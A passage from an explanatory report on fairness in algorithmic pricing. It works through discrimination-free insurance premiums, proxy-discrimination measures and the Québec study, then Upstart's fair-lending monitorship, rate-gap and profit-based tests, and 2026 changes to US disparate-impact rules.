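The best-estimate price uses the group openly. The other two charge everyone with the same permitted factors the same amount, but average the groups' costs differently. An insurer that simply drops the group from its model gets the second price. That price weights each group by its share of the people with those permitted factors, so b's costs count for 80% in town and 20% in the country. The discrimination-free price, which the four researchers proposed in 2022, uses the same weights everywhere. With weights of 50% for each group, the calculations are:

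- Without the group, town: 0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $140 = $132
- Without the group, country: 0.8 × $80 + 0.2 × $120 = $88
- Discrimination-free, town: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $140 = $120
- Discrimination-free, country: 0.5 × $80 + 0.5 × $120 = $100

| Price | Average for a | Average for b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | $84.00 | $136.00 | $52.00 |
| Without the group | $96.80 | $123.20 | $26.40 |
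| Discrimination-free | $104.00 | $116.00 | $12.00 |

Of the $52 gap, $40 is the amount that belonging to b adds to a person's expected cost. The other $12 arises because living in town adds $20, and 80% of b but only 20% of a live there. Dropping the group from the model leaves the $12 and $14.40 of the $40, because the town premium then includes part of the extra cost of b. The discrimination-free price also removes the $14.40, leaving only the $12.

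This is the same omitted-variable reasoning as in the coefficient test applied to Illinois. Town adds $44 to the premium without controlling for the group and $20 after controlling for it.

### What the discrimination-free price costs

Under the discrimination-free price, town customers pay $120 but cost $132 on average, while country customers pay $100 but cost $88. A competitor that still charged country customers $88 could take them and leave the first insurer with the town customers, who cost more than they pay. It would therefore be hard for one insurer to adopt the discrimination-free price alone, and a regulator would probably have to require it of all insurers.

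The discrimination-free price also moves the groups' loss ratios further apart. Under a price that ignores group membership, claims are 87% of premiums for group a and 110% for group b. Under the discrimination-free price, they are 81% and 117%. By the weak form of sufficiency, the insurer therefore overcharges group a more under the discrimination-free price.

Lindholm and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy for a simulated health insurer where women aged 20 to 40 have higher costs. The mean squared error was 100 for the best-estimate price, 197 for the price without sex and 218 for the discrimination-free price. Most of the increase in error came from the ban on using sex rather than from the further correction. The discrimination-free premiums also averaged 39.63, compared with average claims of 41.25, so the insurer would have to raise them by about 4% to break even. The town and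 country example has no such shortfall because b costs $40 more in both places.

Choosing the weights is another difficulty. An insurer can use the groups' shares of its own customers, or a regulator can set the weights. The choice affects the price difference between town and country if the groups' costs differ by more in one place than in the other. If b's cost in town were $160, equal weights would give premiums of $130 in town and $100 in the country, a difference of $30. Weights of 80% for a and 20% for b would give $112 and $88, a difference of $24. Both price lists are free of proxy discrimination under the definition, so it provides no basis for choosing between them.

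### Two measures for any price list

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, set out two measures. The first, which they take from earlier work on sensitivity analysis, is the share of price variance explained by the group:

UF = variance of the groups' average prices ÷ variance of all prices

Premiums are either $132 or $88, so each is $22 from the overall average of $110, and their variance is 22², or 484. Each group's average premium is $13.20 from $110, so the variance of the group averages is 13.2², or 174.24. The ratio of the second variance to the first is 0.36. With the discrimination-free prices, each premium is $10 from the overall average and each group average is $6 from it, so the ratio is 36/100, also 0.36.

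UF stays the same although the gap between the groups falls from $26.40 to $12. Both price lists depend only on place, so the gap is always 60% of the difference between the town and country premiums. The discrimination-free price reduces that difference from $44 to $20, and the gap shrinks in proportion. UF divides the gap by the difference and squares the result, which gives 0.6², or 0.36, for both lists. Any two different premiums for town and country would give the same figure, even $110.01 and $109.99.

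UF therefore shows how closely prices follow group membership, not how much money is involved. It also compares only averages, so it is zero for the eight people in the earlier example.

The second measure, PD, is the distance to the nearest price free of proxy discrimination. Lindholm and colleagues count a price as free of it if it has the form:

c + Σ v(d) × μ(x, d)

The constant c and the weights v(d) must be the same for every customer. The weights can't be negative, and they can add up to anything from 0 to 1. If they add up to 1 and c is zero, this is the discrimination-free price. Smaller weights mix it with a flat charge, which Lindholm and colleagues allow because a price that is the same for everybody can't discriminate by proxy. The measure is then:

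PD = smallest mean squared difference from such a price ÷ variance of all prices

In the example, each group's costs are $20 higher in town than in the country, so a permitted price list can charge between $0 and $20 more in town. The permitted list closest to $132 in town and $88 in the country is $120 in town and $100 in the country, a difference of $12 in each place. PD is therefore 12²/484, or about 0.30.

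| Price | Gap | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | $52.00 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Without the group | $26.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Discrimination-free | $12.00 | 0.36 | 0 |
| $110 for everyone | $0 | 0 | 0 |

The same subtraction gives a figure for each customer. In this example, customers in town pay $12 too much and those in the country pay $12 too little. An auditor with enough data to estimate each group's costs can calculate both versions without knowing how the insurer set its prices.

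However, an ordinary profit margin can change PD. The 2026 paper states that multiplying every price by the same number leaves PD unchanged, but in its worked example, two price lists that differ only by a multiplier and a constant have PD values of 0.25 and 0.44. The limit on the weights causes the difference. If the invented insurer adds 20% to its discrimination-free premiums to cover expenses and profit, it charges $144 in town and $120 in the country. The $24 difference exceeds the $20 limit, so PD rises from 0 to 0.03. An auditor should therefore scale the premiums to match total expected claims before applying the measure.

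### Ethnicity in a real motor portfolio

Lindholm and colleagues tested the measures on 165,511 policy-years of car insurance from around 2000. The insurer, a large unnamed multinational, had recorded customers' ethnicity but didn't use it for pricing. Group 1 had 36 claims per 100 policy-years, while the other four groups had between 23 and 26. The "prices" in the study are a neural network's predictions of claims per year.

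| Price | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | 0.089 | 0.0092 |
| Without ethnicity | 0.064 | 0.0028 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.053 | 0 |

Removing proxy discrimination lowers UF here, unlike in the example, because these prices depend on many factors and the correction changes some more than others. But most of the ethnic difference remains because it comes from factors such as age and type of car, which also predict claims within each ethnic group.

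With a PD of 0.0028, prices typically differ from the nearest permitted ones by about 5% of their standard deviation (the square root of 0.0028 is 0.053). The PD looks negligible partly because the measure squares the differences. Lindholm and colleagues compared the figure with deliberate distortions of the model and concluded that it was material.

Proxy discrimination added as much as about 0.06 predicted claims a year for some members of group 1, compared with an average of 0.25 for all customers. The effect was strongest among young drivers in that group. An auditor who saw only the overall figure could easily have missed these effects on individual customers.

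The paper also uses Shapley values to divide PD among the rating factors, averaging what each factor adds across all combinations of the others. The largest contribution came from a factor whose name the researchers disguised. Its third category included 17% of group 1 and no more than 2% of any other group. Two other factors had negative values, so they reduced proxy discrimination. A regulator who banned every factor correlated with ethnicity might therefore make proxy discrimination worse.

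### Neither kind of fairness implies the other

Counterexamples in the 2024 paper prove that a price can violate all three group criteria without discriminating by proxy, and that a price can satisfy independence and still discriminate by proxy.

In the first counterexample, expected cost depends only on age, so a price based only on age has no proxy discrimination. But male customers are on average ten years older than female customers and pay more on average, which violates independence. Men's claims also vary more than those of women of the same age, which violates the strong form of sufficiency. The price fails separation too.

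The second has two permitted factors, of which only the first affects cost directly. A price calculated without the group still uses the second factor, because it helps to reveal the group. The two factors are equally correlated with the group but enter the price with opposite signs, so the correlations cancel. Premiums therefore have the same distribution in every group, even though customers pay more or less because of a factor that is only a proxy for the group.

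Proxying can also hide a gap. Suppose b still costs $40 more than a, but driving in town is now $24 cheaper than in the country:

| | Group a | Group b | Without the group | Discrimination-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | $76 | $116 | $108 | $96 |
| Country | $100 | $140 | $108 | $120 |

If the insurer sets prices without using group membership, everyone pays $108, because the lower cost of driving in town exactly cancels the higher cost of insuring members of b, more of whom live there. Switching to the discrimination-free price creates a gap of $14.40 against a, whose members mostly live in the country. A regulator who wants to remove both proxy discrimination and group gaps can't assume that reducing one will reduce the other.

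The two papers treat the $108 differently. By the 2024 definition, the insurer's method discriminates by proxy, because the prices would change if the groups moved house and everyone's costs for a given place stayed the same. The 2026 measure is zero, because it allows any flat price. So the insurer's model may have used place to infer the group even when PD is zero.

### Causal premiums and the Québec toolbox

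Discrimination-free pricing treats every permitted factor as legitimate and removes only what that factor reveals about the group. Côté and colleagues describe a stricter causal premium, in which each factor counts only as far as it affects claims. To build one, an actuary draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. In their illustration, the car model affects the cost of claims directly, while credit history is correlated with that cost only because income influences both.

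One objection to the town and country example is that b may cost $40 more because its members drive further. Place may then partly stand in for mileage, which does affect risk, and the correction would remove that useful information along with the guess about the group. An insurer that collected mileage could charge for it directly, and the group might no longer matter. The data alone can't show whether mileage explains the difference.

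Lindholm and colleagues avoid causal claims because insurers can't observe everything that affects accidents, such as a driver's health or state of mind on the day, and many correlations in a portfolio arise only from who happened to buy a policy. Under additional assumptions, the discrimination-free price equals the causal effect of the permitted factors, but insurers can rarely verify those assumptions. Côté and colleagues use the same price as their causal benchmark, assuming that no unobserved factor distorts it.

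Their toolbox compares five premiums. Three are Lindholm's, but the discrimination-free price is now called "aware". The "corrective" premium adjusts the best estimate separately for each group until the groups' premium distributions match. The "hyperaware" premium comes as close to the corrective one as possible without using group membership.

They applied all five to about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017, treating a low credit score as the protected attribute because it is linked to income and race. The table gives the Wasserstein distances between customers with low and high credit scores:

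| Premium | Distance in loss ratios | Distance in premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | 0.04 | $117 |
| Without the credit score | 0.28 | $63 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.34 | $50 |
| Hyperaware | 0.39 | $50 |
| Corrective | 0.60 | $1 |

Dropping the credit score removed $54 of the difference, and correcting for proxies removed another $13. Only the corrective premium came close to parity, and it did so by setting different prices for people who differ only in credit score. Lindholm and colleagues call this paradoxical because the insurer ends one form of discrimination by using the protected attribute directly.

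The toolbox also calculates each customer's "proxy vulnerability", the premium without the credit score minus the discrimination-free premium. Most customers gained a few dollars. The largest losses were among drivers with less than three years' experience and no property insurance, who made up 1.6% of the portfolio. Their median overcharge was $70, about 13% of their average claims of $540. These figures are much easier to act on than a PD of 0.0028, because an insurer can see who is affected and by how much.

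Their "implied propensity" is suited to auditing finished prices. It is the weight on one group's cost that would produce a given premium. In the town and country example, a premium of $132 in town implies a weight of 80% on b, and $120 implies 50%. A weight above 100% would mean the insurer charges everyone in town more than the expected cost of b, the costlier group.

The study can't show whether the Québec insurer's prices were fair, because the researchers altered its tariff to protect confidential information. Insurers in the province could also use credit scores at the time.

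### Prices that don't react to the group

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, treat a price as fair if it does not react to a small change in the protected attribute while the permitted factors stay fixed. They measure this reaction, then look for the smallest change to the probabilities behind the price that brings the reaction to zero. The method covers premiums with a loading for risk, such as those that reflect the worst 5% of outcomes, whereas Lindholm and colleagues consider only expected cost. It can also handle several protected attributes by correcting for each one separately and then combining the results.

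Miao and Pesenti require expected losses to stay the same as in the original model, to avoid cross-subsidies. If this requirement applies to each combination of permitted factors, as their notation suggests, a premium equal to expected cost can't change. The hypothetical insurer would still charge $132 and $88. The method would change only the loading for risk and leave in place the $14.40 that Lindholm and colleagues attribute to proxying.

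The experiment also makes more sense for age than for ethnicity, because it multiplies the attribute by a number slightly above 1, which has no obvious meaning for categories. Miao and Pesenti replace the category codes with a smooth variable that clusters around them, but they acknowledge that the codes are often arbitrary. An auditor would need to check that different codes give similar prices.

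Some researchers look for a compromise instead of a single standard. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) describes a continuum with solidarity between groups at one end and premiums that match expected loss at the other.

### From the cost model to the market price

The prices so far are estimates of cost. An insurer then adds a markup, which may depend on how likely a customer is to leave for a competitor. Suppose the invented insurer adopts the discrimination-free prices of $120 and $100, then finds that town customers rarely compare quotes. It adds 15% in town and 5% in the country, which brings the prices to $138 and $105. The gap between the groups rises from $12 to $19.80, and people in town now pay more than the $132 they paid before the reform. An auditor who examined only the cost model would miss both increases.

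Equal prices can also hide unequal markups. The Australian Actuaries Institute describes a group that has lower risk but is less likely to shop around. If it costs $400 to insure a woman and $500 to insure a man, and everyone pays $550, the insurer earns $150 on each woman and $50 on each man.

In *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing*, Huang and Shimao model the whole pricing process, including demand and the choice of final price. They use two French car insurance datasets, with gender as the protected attribute, and examine fairness rules and bans on price optimisation, the practice of setting markups by customers' willingness to pay.

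The effects depended on competition. According to Actuaries Institute slides on this work, fairness rules could be costly for both men and women when there was only one insurer. In a competitive market, a ban on price optimisation could make both better off. Huang told UNSW BusinessThink that a loss of less than 1% in predictive accuracy could reduce an insurer's profit by 3% to more than 4%, with some customers gaining and others losing. A fairness correction can therefore be costly even if it increases error only slightly.

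*Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) describes a growing literature on where to put fairness constraints in the process from prediction to decision. For proxy discrimination in premiums, the example above suggests testing the final price, whatever constraints the insurer puts on its cost model. PD can be used for this because it works for any price list, but a high value would not show whether the discrimination came from the cost model or the markup.

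Even for the final price, equality can mean several things. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, compare four definitions. Suppose a seller spends $20 to serve any customer. In group H, the most that people would pay is spread evenly from $0 to $100, and in group L from $0 to $40. The seller makes the most profit by charging H $60 and L $30, which gives:

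| What fairness would equalise | Group H | Group L |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $60 | $30 |
| Demand, the share who buy | 40% | 25% |
| Consumer surplus, the average gain per person | $8.00 | $1.25 |
| No-purchase valuation, the average value to those who don't buy | $30 | $15 |

Cohen and colleagues find that, when demand is linear as it is here, a small amount of price fairness increases social welfare, but too much can reduce it. In the example, welfare (the value to buyers minus the seller's costs) starts at $27.75 for one person from each group. Narrowing the price difference from $30 to $27 raises it to about $28.40. But if the law requires a single price, the seller does best by keeping the $60 price, so nobody in L buys and welfare falls to $24.

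Equalising demand or consumer surplus always reduces welfare in their model, while equalising no-purchase valuations always increases it. In the example, equalising no-purchase valuations keeps the seller from pricing everyone in L out. If nobody in L buys, the average valuation of its non-buyers is only $20, and the seller can match that only by cutting H's price to $40. The seller would rather charge both groups about $39, which raises welfare to about $31.

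Insurance is more complicated, because some customers cost more to serve than others and some cover is compulsory. But the same danger applies to voluntary cover. A regulator who equalises premiums would also need to check which customers stop buying, or which ones insurers stop accepting.

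## Upstart's loans: approval ratios and interest rate gaps

Upstart runs an American online platform that arranges personal loans for banks and other lenders. Its model largely determines who gets a loan and at what interest rate. High risk scores and high rates are unfavourable to applicants. Between 2021 and 2024, an independent monitor published four reports on whether the model disadvantaged any group. Black applicants got loans noticeably less often than white applicants, but the monitor considered the gaps in interest rates too small to need further review. The two findings are closely connected, because Upstart refuses people whose interest rate would be too high.

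The monitoring followed a 2020 complaint by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center that Upstart's use of education data could harm communities of colour, including people who had attended historically Black colleges. Both groups and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as monitor. Before the tests began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes, with an adjustment that put colleges with mostly minority students level with the rest on average. The tests cover only the revised model, so they don't show whether the change helped.

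### Three outputs and two limits

According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), Upstart processes an application in three stages:

1. The model predicts how likely the applicant is to default or to repay early.
2. A pricing engine converts these predictions into an annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of the loan.
3. If the APR is within a lender's limits, the applicant gets an offer. If it is above the maximum of every eligible lender, Upstart refuses the application.

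The monitor measured the gap at each stage for people who applied in the first quarter of 2021:

| Output | Measure | Gap counts if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted default risk | Standardised mean difference | above 0.30 | Gaps against Black, Hispanic and female applicants, all below the limit |
| APR | Standardised mean difference | above 0.30 | Gaps against the same groups, all below the limit |
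| Approval | Impact ratio | below 0.90 | Below the limit for Black applicants; a smaller gap against women |

A gap also had to be statistically significant to count. The 0.90 limit is stricter than the four-fifths rule. Relman Colfax argues that a lender can change an automated model and predict the effects fairly well, whereas an employer that replaces a hiring test can't be confident that the new one will be valid or fairer. A smaller gap is therefore enough reason for a lender to look for a better model.

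To isolate the model's effect, the monitor used the same loan amount and term for every applicant and left out people who met no lender's own minimum requirements. It estimated race from surnames and addresses, and weighted each applicant by the probability of belonging to each group.

The analysis did not control for creditworthiness. Two credit criteria may predict default equally well but affect Black applicants differently, and controlling for the one in use would hide that difference. A gap therefore only triggered a search for a less discriminatory model, and did not by itself show that Upstart had broken the law.

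Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that the approval gap for Black applicants persisted into early 2022. The gap in their risk scores was also above 0.30 in data from the third quarter of 2021.

The monitor found price disparities, but they were below its limit. The parties' press releases overstated how favorable this result was. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) announced that there were no significant price disparities, "suggesting" that no protected group had received unfair offers. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) went further, stating that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

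### The same rate gap can pass or fail

The standardised mean difference (SMD) for interest rates is:

SMD = (group's average APR − comparison group's average APR) ÷ standard deviation of all APRs

Suppose Black applicants have an average APR of 21.5% and white applicants 20%. On a $10,000 loan with monthly payments over three years, the extra 1.5 points cost $7.69 a month, or $277 in total. As with insurance premiums, whether this gap passes depends on how much the rates vary:

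| Standard deviation of APRs | SMD for a 1.5-point gap | Within the limit? | Largest gap allowed | Cost of the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.38 | No | 1.2 points | $221 |
| 6 points | 0.25 | Yes | 1.8 points | $332 |
| 10 points | 0.15 | Yes | 3 points | $557 |

A lender could lower its SMD by raising the rates of a few borrowers in each group, as long as the gap in averages stayed the same.

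The monitor took the 0.30 limit from common practice at financial institutions. If both groups' rates are bell-shaped and equally spread, an SMD of 0.30 means that about 62% of the disadvantaged group have a rate above the other group's average. The public reports don't give Upstart's exact SMDs, so outsiders can't convert the gaps into dollars or tell an SMD of 0.29 from one of 0.01, since both would pass.

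The limits for price and approval are also not equally strict. Suppose both groups' APRs are bell-shaped and equally spread, and the SMD is 0.20, well within the limit. As with New York's hiring scores, the impact ratio then falls as the cut-off gets stricter, which here means a lower maximum APR:

| White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 0.96 |
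| 80% | 74% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 30% | 23% | 0.78 |

With the same model and the same rates, a lender passes both tests if it approves 80% or more of white applicants, but passes only the price test if it approves half of them. A single gap in predicted risk could therefore have produced both of Upstart's results, so they don't show that its approvals were more biased than its prices.

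### How refusals shrink the rate gap

That example uses the rate that the model would give every applicant, but auditors often see only the rates of people who got a loan. Suppose the model sets these APRs for five applicants in each group:

- White applicants: 12%, 16%, 20%, 24% and 28%
- Black applicants: 12%, 18%, 24%, 30% and 36%

The results depend on the lender's maximum:

| Maximum APR | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio | Average APR, white | Average APR, Black | SMD |
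|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 20% | 24% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 20% | 21% | 0.16 |
| 25% | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| 20% | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 16% | 15% | −0.31 |

With a maximum interest rate of 36%, the lender passes the approval test but fails the price test. Lowering the maximum to 30% reverses both results, because the lender now refuses the Black applicant with the highest rate. At 20%, Black borrowers appear to get lower rates than white borrowers, although nobody's rate has fallen.

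Relman Colfax recognised that a bank with a low maximum might have a larger approval gap and a bank with a high maximum might have a larger price gap. The monitor tested the bank with the highest maximum on the platform, so the approval gap could be wider at banks with lower maximums.

A lender can largely avoid the problem by calculating the gap in the rates the model gives all applicants, including rejected ones. In the example, that gap is 4 points whatever the maximum. An outside auditor with only loan records can't do this, but should at least report approval rates alongside the price gap.

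The 2021 report doesn't make clear whether the monitor's APR figures included refused applicants. When the monitor later compared Upstart's model with possible replacements, it counted only people whom both models would approve. This is a fair way to compare the rates two models give the same people, but it leaves out anyone whom only the replacement would approve, and these people are likely to have relatively high rates.

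### The search for a less discriminatory model

The monitor retrained the model with different combinations of variables and settings to find a version that narrowed the approval gap without becoming much less accurate. It measured accuracy with Upstart's own error metric, which covers both default and early repayment. On repeated tests, the current model's average error had a standard error of 10 points, so the monitor accepted any alternative whose error was no more than 10 points higher.

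Relman Colfax concentrated on two candidates:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |
| Change in number of loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models also reduced the APR gap for Black borrowers. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was complete. The profit estimates assume that the old model's predictions were correct, although the monitor found that all three models overestimated defaults. Some people Upstart refused would therefore probably have repaid, but the data contain no repayment records for them.

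Upstart accepted most of the recommendations, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). It agreed to look for alternatives whenever a group's impact ratio fell below 0.90, but it would not accept the tolerance for error. It argued that its business depends on attracting money from lenders and investors who care about accuracy, and that it should compare the two models' errors directly.

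Upstart has a good statistical argument, because errors that two models share cancel out in a direct comparison, as they did in the corrected proxy test on the Illinois quotes. But a difference can be detectable without mattering in practice. One alternative the monitor tried was 8.9 points worse on held-out loans from the same years as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The monitor warned that lenders would rarely adopt a fairer model if it had to match the existing model's accuracy exactly, because they have already optimised the existing model for accuracy. Still, a 3.6% loss of expected profit is not obviously negligible, and the parties never resolved the disagreement.

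### Comparing rates at equal credit risk

The monitor's measures don't show whether a group pays more than its risk justifies. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main weakness of impact ratios, because lower approval rates or higher interest rates may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness.

The usual remedy is to compare people with similar measured risk, which is a test of conditional demographic parity. For example, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) cites evidence from 2023 that applicants of colour were refused mortgages more often than white applicants regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Such comparisons can mislead if the lender uses information that the researchers don't have, and Coots and colleagues note that online lenders may use thousands of variables.

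If the model ignores sex, an analysis that controls for every variable in the application finds no gap, because a man and a woman with identical applications always get the same rate, though that rate may be wrong for both of them.

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, recovers nothing from borrowers who default and wants a return of 8%. Its model predicts a 7% chance of default for a certain kind of application, so it charges 16.1% interest. But 8% of the men with such applications default, and 6% of the women do. Rates that matched their risk would be 17.4% for the men and 14.9% for the women. Both groups pay the same rate, but the error shows in the lender's returns, which are 6.8% on the men and 9.2% on the women.

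### A test based on profit

Coots and colleagues use this reasoning, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, to test a large American online lending platform that they don't name. If rates match risk, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. The measure is the internal rate of return, the rate r at which the repayments are worth as much as the original loan:

amount lent = Σ repayment in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t

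They added up the monthly payments for each group and converted the result to an annual rate. Their main data were 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with repayment records and all the variables in the platform's risk model. As at Upstart, race was estimated from names and addresses.

The annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. Black borrowers and men therefore got better rates relative to their risk than the other groups. If borrowers make every payment on time, the 0.8-point difference between men and women is worth about $134 on a $10,000 loan over three years.

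A group can be undercharged by this standard and still pay higher rates. In the one-year example, a group with a 5% default rate should pay 13.7%, and a group with a 10% default rate should pay 20%. If the lender charges the riskier group only 18%, it still pays 4.3 percentage points more than the other group, but the lender earns 6.2% on it instead of 8%. The same loans would therefore count as unfavourable to the riskier group under an SMD but favourable under the profit test.

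The profit test also largely avoids infra-marginality, because a lender that sets every rate correctly should earn about the same return on every group, even if default rates differ between groups.

### Three explanations for the profit gap

Lenders may want a higher return on riskier loans, which would produce a profit gap without any error. This platform raised its target return with risk. But its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so their loans should have been slightly more profitable than average.

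Shopping around could also affect the results if Black borrowers and men were more likely to turn down expensive offers. Coots and colleagues used applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate the returns if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested. The gaps between groups remained similar.

The best-supported explanation is that the risk model was miscalibrated. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same variables. The substitute underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them among women. Among borrowers to whom the platform gave the same APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, which is consistent with the substitute's errors. This comparison tests sufficiency using the price as the score, and an auditor can run it without seeing the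 lender's model.

Some of the error may have been impossible to foresee, because three-year loans from 2019 ran through the COVID-19 pandemic. If the pandemic affected the groups' finances differently, rates that were reasonable in 2019 could look wrong afterwards. The researchers cite other studies that found similar errors in credit scores for Black borrowers and for women, so the pandemic is less likely to be the whole explanation.

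The profit test can't detect unfair refusals. A lender could turn away Black applicants at random and charge the rest the correct rates, and its profits would still be equal across groups. Approvals therefore need a separate test.

Adding race and sex to the substitute model corrected its calibration. The researchers estimated the effects of using it:

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average APR |
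|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| Other racial and ethnic groups | +1 point | Little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | Little change |

The correction would make rates match risk more closely, but it would also lower the impact ratio for Black applicants, which the Upstart monitor was trying to raise. A lender can't meet both standards just by making its predictions more accurate. US law also prohibits the correction, because it bars lenders from using race or sex to predict credit risk.

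### What a lender may justify

A lender accused of disparate impact can defend its policy by showing a legitimate reason for it. Coots and colleagues say that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a reason for disparities in lending. A lender could therefore defend charging a group higher rates by showing that the group's loans have higher expected losses, but not by showing that its members are less likely to shop around. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a federal court in Massachusetts rejected "market forces" as a justification for racial differences in loan terms.

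Relman Colfax considers the law less settled and thinks predicting early repayment would probably also count as a legitimate aim. Early repayment costs the lender interest, but it doesn't make someone a bad credit risk, so charging a higher rate for it might fail the stricter standard. Even a justified model may be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the lender's needs, which is why Upstart and the monitor argued over the tolerance for error.

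Federal regulators have since rejected disparate impact in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in credit, and its implementing rules, Regulation B, had recognised an "effects test" since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the statute contains no language about effects and that the old rule relied only on legislative history. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 and adds that courts may not agree with the bureau. KPMG notes that the ban on intentional discrimination remains.

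The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act covers disparate impact. It ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act does, but that act applies to housing-related loans, not most personal loans. Rouzer reports that two civil rights and community development groups sued over the new rule in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes their suit as the second over the rule.

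If the bureau's interpretation stands, the federal credit act allows a lender to use a neutral model that overestimates women's risk, but forbids it to correct the error by using sex. State law may still require lenders to look for another remedy. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules. The industry is challenging New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).
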